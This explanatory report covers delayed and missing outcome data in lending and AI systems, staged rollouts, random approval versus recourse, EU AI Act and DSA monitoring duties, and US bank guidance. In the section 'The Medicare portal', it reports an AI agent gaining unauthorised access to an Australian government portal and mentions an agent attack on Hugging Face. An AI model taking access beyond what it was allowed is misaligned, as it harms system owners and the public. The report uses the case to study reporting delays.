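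A lender can limit its losses while it waits for outcomes by using a staged rollout, which starts with a small share of cases and expands only as outcomes confirm that the system works. Suppose the lender starts approving the refused group but caps the number of loans whose performance window is still open at 600, which allows 50 a month. If the true default rate is 30%, it will lose about $45,000 on the loans it makes in the first year, instead of the $450,000 it would lose by approving everyone. If the true rate is 12%, the cap will cost it about $324,000 in forgone profit. The right cap therefore depends on how likely the lender thinks each rate is.

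After three monthly cohorts have matured, the lender has 150 outcomes. If 18 of those loans (12%) have defaulted, that is more than two standard deviations below the 30 defaults expected at the break-even rate, and the lender could reasonably raise the cap. It should not raise it merely because the newest loans have few missed payments, since some loans go bad late, but many early missed payments are a good reason to stop.

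Tying growth to matured outcomes would also have restrained Zillow, because a cap on unsold homes would have forced it to slow down until it saw more resale prices.

Decisions that an operator can reverse are safer to make before the outcomes arrive. A lender can reduce an unused credit limit but can't recall a loan the borrower has spent. The Nigerian lender started with loans of about $3 to $36, due after 28 days, and offered larger ones to people who repaid. It therefore learned something about each new borrower within weeks, at little risk. But repaying $15 after a month is weak evidence that someone could repay $1,000 over a year.

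### Objections to random decisions

A random approval can harm the borrower. At a default rate of 30%, 15 of the 50 test borrowers would default, and their damaged credit records could keep them from borrowing later. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* adds that applicants may take an offer to mean that the lender is confident they can repay.

The trials give mixed evidence about how often borrowers suffer. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman compared the marginal refused applicants whom the computer had selected with the rest after six to twelve months. Those selected were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and about 6 points less likely to report hunger at home, but they reported somewhat more stress. Their credit scores were no worse after two years. In Nigeria, automatic approval improved well-being by 0.28 standard deviations after about three months, and Björkegren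 and colleagues found no large harm to finances. However, only 1,618 of the 46,937 applicants were in the final survey sample, and people in serious trouble may have been less willing to answer. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a trial with small businesses in Manila, whose results did not support the expectation that profits, business size and household spending would rise.

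A lender can reduce the harm by making test loans small. It could also promise not to pursue defaulters, but borrowers might then repay less often, and the test would no longer show how ordinary borrowers behave. Keeping defaults off credit files would protect borrowers but harm other lenders, who could not see the debts.

Another objection is that a lottery treats identical applicants differently. A lender can reply that they all have the same chance, and that near the cutoff a small difference in score already decides who gets a loan. Still, "you were not drawn" is a poor explanation for someone who needs the money. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* notes that random decisions are hard to justify where applicants are entitled to know why a lender refused them.

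People can also apply more than once. With a 5% chance each month, someone who applied every month for a year would have a 46% chance of getting a loan, so the sample would contain too many persistent applicants. The lender can prevent this by drawing once for each person and keeping the result.

The law may limit who can take part. If a lender must check that every borrower can afford the repayments, it can include only applicants who pass, and it will learn nothing about the rest. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* says the legality of random decisions depends on context. They might seem fair in lending, but in predicting whether someone will reoffend they could violate the right to equal treatment under the US Constitution.

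Detention is a harder case for moral reasons too. Releasing defendants at random would expose other people to the risk of crime, and detaining them at random would take away their liberty to collect data. Comparing lenient and strict judges provides some of the missing outcomes without randomizing decisions, but none for defendants whom every judge would detain.

A randomized medical trial is easier to defend when doctors don't know which treatment is better than when they have good reason to think one group would get worse care. Random testing can also do harm. To find cancers that its software misses, a hospital could biopsy a random sample of the skin marks that the software rated harmless, but most of those patients would have an unnecessary procedure. Re-examining a random sample after six months would be less invasive, but the hospital would find the missed cancers later.

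### Recourse

Recourse means telling refused people what they could change to get a different decision. A lender might tell an applicant that it would approve her if she paid off $2,000 of her card debt. If she pays it off and gets the loan, her repayment record enters the data. The lender doesn't have to choose whom to approve by lottery, and the applicant can decide whether to take part.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* compares recourse with random approval in simulations where the first model wrongly refused an entire group. The table shows results for a setting where every feature the model used affected repayment. The random methods approved 1% of refused applicants, and the AUC covers all applicants, including those refused.

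| Method | Applicants from the group approved | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0% | 0.671 |
| Approve at random | 14.6% | 0.738 |
| Approve at random, favouring the lowest-rated | 21.3% | 0.744 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.727 |
| Recourse and random approval | 53.0% | 0.738 |
| Group never shut out | 58.6% | 0.777 |

Recourse got far more of the group approved than random approval did, but the resulting model was slightly less accurate. This may be partly because people who follow the advice have changed by the time they get a loan. Their outcomes show how applicants repay after paying off their debts, which is different from how they would have repaid before. The simulation also assumed that every refused applicant carried out the changes, so it probably overstates how many people recourse would reach. In practice, people with spare money or time would be the most likely to succeed, so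 the outcomes would be a filtered sample.

The advice can fail even when people follow it. In about 20% of cases in this simulation, the lender had retrained its model by the time the applicant returned, and the change she had made was no longer enough. A lender can avoid this by guaranteeing approval to anyone who makes the agreed change, but it must then approve even applicants whom the new model rates as too risky.

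Recourse also depends on asking applicants for a change that makes them more likely to repay. If paying off card debt does this, both the borrower and the lender benefit. If the model favours people who have had the same phone number for years, an applicant could keep her number and get a loan without becoming any more likely to repay. If the model refuses her because of her age, recourse can't help her. Random approval can still provide outcomes for people like her, which is why *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* recommends combining it with recourse when a lender doesn't know which features affect repayment.

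## Do the legal duties to monitor fit the delay?

The EU's AI Act requires companies to monitor some systems after they go into use, and its Digital Services Act requires the largest websites to assess the risks they create. American regulators advise banks on how to check their models. Most of these rules allow for outcomes that arrive late, but none requires anyone to obtain an outcome that would otherwise never exist. For example, neither EU nor US law requires a lender to make test loans to people it would otherwise refuse.

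### Which credit scoring is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of sensitive uses, includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The model that misjudged seasonal workers would therefore be high-risk, but a card network's fraud model or a model that scores only companies would not. A listed system can be exempt if it plays a minor part in a decision, but not if it profiles individuals, as credit scoring normally does.

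Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, but Michigan's fraud software, MiDAS, might have fallen outside the Act. The Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate its output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes both MiDAS and Robodebt's income averaging.

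### What the 2026 Omnibus did to the dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The postponement covers credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU said it postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

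The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't take effect until the later dates. So in December 2026, neither article seems to bind any lender yet.

Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption gives lenders a reason to leave their models alone. Suppose two lenders install similar models in early 2027 that underestimate defaults among seasonal workers. If one lender finds the error and redesigns its model in 2028, it takes on all the duties, while the other stays exempt if it never checks. The Omnibus does not make clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change of design.

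### Who has to collect the outcomes

The Act divides monitoring duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both, while a bank that buys one from a software company is only the deployer.

| Article | Duty | Who | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | Provider | Before the system goes on the market |
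| 15 | Limit harmful feedback loops in systems that go on learning | Provider | None stated |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs | Deployer | Logs kept for at least six months |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance | Provider | The system's whole lifetime |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | Usually 15 days after becoming aware |

Article 72's monitoring duty fits late outcomes well. Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the article, which requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse relevant performance data throughout the system's lifetime. A borrower's default in the fourth year of a five-year loan is still relevant.

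The same article says only that the data "may be provided by deployers". A software company that sells a scoring model has no repayment records of its own, so it depends on its customers for them. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The software company can ask for repayment records in its instructions or its contract. If it doesn't, it may learn little more than whether the software works. The Act treats banks as meeting the deployer's monitoring duty if they follow the financial rules on internal governance.

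The six-month minimum for keeping logs is shorter than a typical performance window. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could not link a label that arrived after twelve months to the score and model version behind the decision. Under the Act, however, the period must also suit the system's purpose, and banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires. A lender with a twelve-month window should therefore treat six months as far too short.

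Refused applicants are a harder problem. Osborne Clarke's copy defines post-market monitoring as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use" of a system, but that experience never includes repayment records for refused applicants.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing this problem. It requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. A credit model that learns only from the applicants it approved poses this risk. But most lenders retrain a model offline and then install the new version, and it is debatable whether such a model "continues to learn". A lender could also comply by adjusting its training data without obtaining any new outcomes.

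Article 14 relies on human overseers. The provider must enable them to notice anomalies, avoid over-relying on the system, and override it. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty requires telling overseers how their past decisions turned out, and without that information even an experienced reviewer may not learn what an error looks like.

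The Omnibus does make it easier for a lender to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. To compare default rates between ethnic groups, it would have to set a retention period long enough for the loans to mature, and the comparison would still cover only the people it approved.

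### A deadline that starts when someone notices

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it establishes before the deadline that the system probably caused the incident.

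The time between an incident and the report is

time to detect + time to report,

and these deadlines limit only the second part. Suppose a lender's model starts wrongly refusing women in January 2028, in breach of EU equality law, and the lender discovers this in March 2031. A report two weeks later would be on time, more than three years after the first unlawful refusal. If the lender never discovered the pattern, the deadline would never start.

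A reporting deadline can hardly start before the provider learns of an incident, since nobody can report what they don't know. Reporting under Article 73 can therefore be only as complete as the monitoring under Article 72. A provider that monitors less carefully will find and report fewer incidents, unless a regulator checks its monitoring.

Many costly errors would not count as serious incidents anyway. Osborne Clarke's copy limits the term to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. Thousands of underpriced loans to seasonal workers would probably not qualify, even though they would leave some borrowers with debts they could not pay.

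### The Medicare portal

A recent case in Australia shows how much of the delay can come before anyone is aware of an incident. In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI was researching public medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's account. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the same dates for the access, the email and the report to the Signals Directorate.

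| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

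OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the event. OpenAI took roughly 58 days to discover what had happened and about 26 more to email the notice. A 15-day limit starting when OpenAI became aware would have brought the notice forward to about the end of August, but would not have shortened the first 58 days.

OpenAI found the activity only because its agents' separate attack on the company Hugging Face in July had led it to review earlier training and evaluation work. The Australian government had not detected it either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records, and reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed the breach.

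OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company that reports early may have to correct itself, but an early report would have let the agency start checking its server in August. The agency also took another 12 days to ask for details after the notice arrived, so part of the delay was its own.

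EU law did not govern this incident. The AI Act covers systems that companies supply or use in the EU, or whose output people use there, and the portal was Australian. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* describes the system as a research model, and the Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Access to statistical files also probably would not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The case therefore only illustrates how a time limit counted from awareness would have worked.

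### Very large websites

Recommendation systems mostly fall under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and Pinterest. Each company must assess the serious risks of its service at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The assessment must consider how the recommendation system contributes to these risks. The company must also take measures to reduce them and pay for an independent audit every year.

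The list of risks includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so the assessment must cover outcomes that may take years to develop, not just clicks. The company repeats the assessment each year, so it can include effects that were not visible the year before. But the Act leaves the choice of evidence largely to the company. The company does not have to ask users whether they are glad they saw what they were shown, or keep a random group off a new system for a year. It could therefore base much of its assessment on the engagement data it already has.

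The Omnibus makes these assessments the starting point for AI systems built into such platforms. The European Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets outside researchers look for effects that a company has missed. They can request data that is already public on the company's platform, and those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study the risks to society or how well the company reduces them. A vetted researcher might request the results of the company's experiments on its recommendations and combine them with a survey of consenting users. Researchers can't obtain what the company never recorded, such as whether someone followed bad medical advice from a video.

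By the end of 2025, the most visible results of Article 40 were disputes over access. In October, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. The procedure for requesting internal data had opened only on 29 October, which left no time to study effects that take a year to appear.

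### Guidance for American banks

For fifteen years, SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was the main American text on checking bank models. It told banks to compare a model's forecasts with what later happened. If a forecast covered a long period, banks were also to use early warning measures and shorter-term tests while they waited for the final outcomes.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other banking regulators on 17 April, replaces SR 11-7. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the regulators withdrew, including 1997 guidance on how examiners should assess credit scoring models.

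The revised guidance on model risk management is explicitly not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." Any recommendation in the guidance to compare forecasts with outcomes is therefore advice. Regulators will still criticise poor risk management that is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law (KPMG, 2026).

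That condition suits some errors better than others. A bank that approves too many bad loans may eventually lose enough to threaten its safety, although examiners who wait for losses will act after the loans have gone bad. Wrongly refusing thousands of good applicants reduces a bank's profit but leaves it safe, so a regulator concerned with bank safety has little reason to look for false refusals unless they suggest illegal discrimination.

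### Notices to refused applicants

Refused applicants in the United States have a separate protection. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If the refusal relied on a credit report, another law entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it.

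These notices are fast, and they reach people the lender would otherwise hear nothing more about. They work best for errors of fact. For example, an applicant who learns that the lender refused her over a missed car payment can reply that she has never owned a car.

Notices that give the reason for a refusal are poor at exposing errors in the model. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because she has a short credit history, and the model estimates that 30% of people like her default, when the true rate is 12%. Her notice correctly gives her short history as the reason, but it contains nothing that would reveal the overestimate, so she can't know about it.

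### What practitioners told NIST

The people who would have to do the monitoring describe many of the same difficulties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their views for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of an AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers.

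Participants complained that they lacked good "ground truth", meaning reliable labels against which to check a system's output. A paper cited by Rao and colleagues describes such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also said that some performance measures require keeping extra logs and tracking a system over the long term. User surveys do not easily solve the problem. One participant expected people either to ignore pop-up questions or to answer only when unhappy, which would filter the feedback in the same way as complaints.

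Organisations also share information about failures poorly. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents and did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants thought incident monitoring relied too much on news coverage. A company that wants to share its records may be unable to because they contain personal data or because it has promised its customers confidentiality.

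The comments are anonymous and come from notes, not recordings. Most concern generative AI, such as chatbots, and the participants had an interest in monitoring. The workshops are therefore good evidence of which problems practitioners run into, but they don't show how common each problem is, and they didn't test any remedies.

### Flexible duties or required outcome data?

European and American regulators have recently chosen a flexible approach to monitoring. The AI Act originally required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Union argues that this lets providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. American regulators likewise say that checks should match a bank's size, complexity and the risk of its models.

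Practitioners' experience supports part of this argument. Participants in the NIST workshops said that which measures are useful depends heavily on how a system is used, and several said thorough monitoring is expensive. One described waiting months for approval of studies that did not need a full ethics review. Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly when the technology changes.

A badly designed rule could make feedback worse. Suppose a regulator required every lender to report default rates within six months of making a loan. On the invented default curve used earlier, 100 of 1,000 loans eventually default, but only 8 do so in the first six months. Lenders would report a rate of 0.8% when the final rate was 10%, and might start choosing borrowers who were unlikely to default within that period. Workshop participants also worried about this effect, citing Goodhart's law, the observation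 that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it.

Critics start with companies' incentives. One workshop participant said that developers and users of AI lack requirements or other incentives to worry about harm to people. Another asked how anyone could trust companies' internal checks when so many had failed. Outcome data is expensive, and collecting it may reveal problems that a company then has to fix or report. A flexible duty lets the company choose measures that are cheap and likely to look good. Such measures miss errors like a lender's false refusals and those affecting the silent claimants in Michigan.

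Regulators would resolve much of the disagreement by letting each industry choose which outcome to measure but requiring companies to disclose what they have not observed. A lender could state that it has complete outcome data only for loans made up to September 2025, and none for the 40% of applicants it refused. It already holds the records needed for both statements, so disclosure would cost little. A regulator could then see which loans and applicants the lender's accuracy figures don't cover.

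Requiring organizations to obtain missing outcomes is much harder to justify in lending than in public benefits. A bank would have to make loans it expects to lose money on, while a benefits agency could audit a random sample of decisions it has already made.
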